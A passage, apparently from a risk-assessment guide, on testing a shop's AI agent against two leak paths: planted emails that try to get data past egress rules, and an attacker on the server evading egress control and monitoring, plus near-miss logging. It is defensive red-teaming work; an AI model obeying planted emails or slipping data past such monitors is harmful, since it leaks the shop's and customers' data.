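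The shop can use the same test to check a repair. If the egress rules work as planned, path A's probability falls to 0.005, and the shop would need about 600 runs without a leak to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Testers should be free to change their approach between runs, because a fixed set of emails measures resistance only to those emails.

Path B is harder to test. Testers can start with control of the server and measure how often they get data past egress control and monitoring, but v also depends on the skill and tools of unknown attackers. The team therefore has to estimate v from evidence of exploitation and give it a wide range.

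After the tests, staff can keep the estimates up to date by recording the attacks that a layer stopped and the times they found a layer switched off. Bridges and colleagues estimate that chemical plants should report 20 to 100 such near misses for every actual loss, but report about two. Near misses are easier to record for an agent than in a plant because the agent has logs. If the shop records which layer stopped each planted email, it can see when many more of them reach the egress control in a month and recalculate the ranking before anything has leaked.
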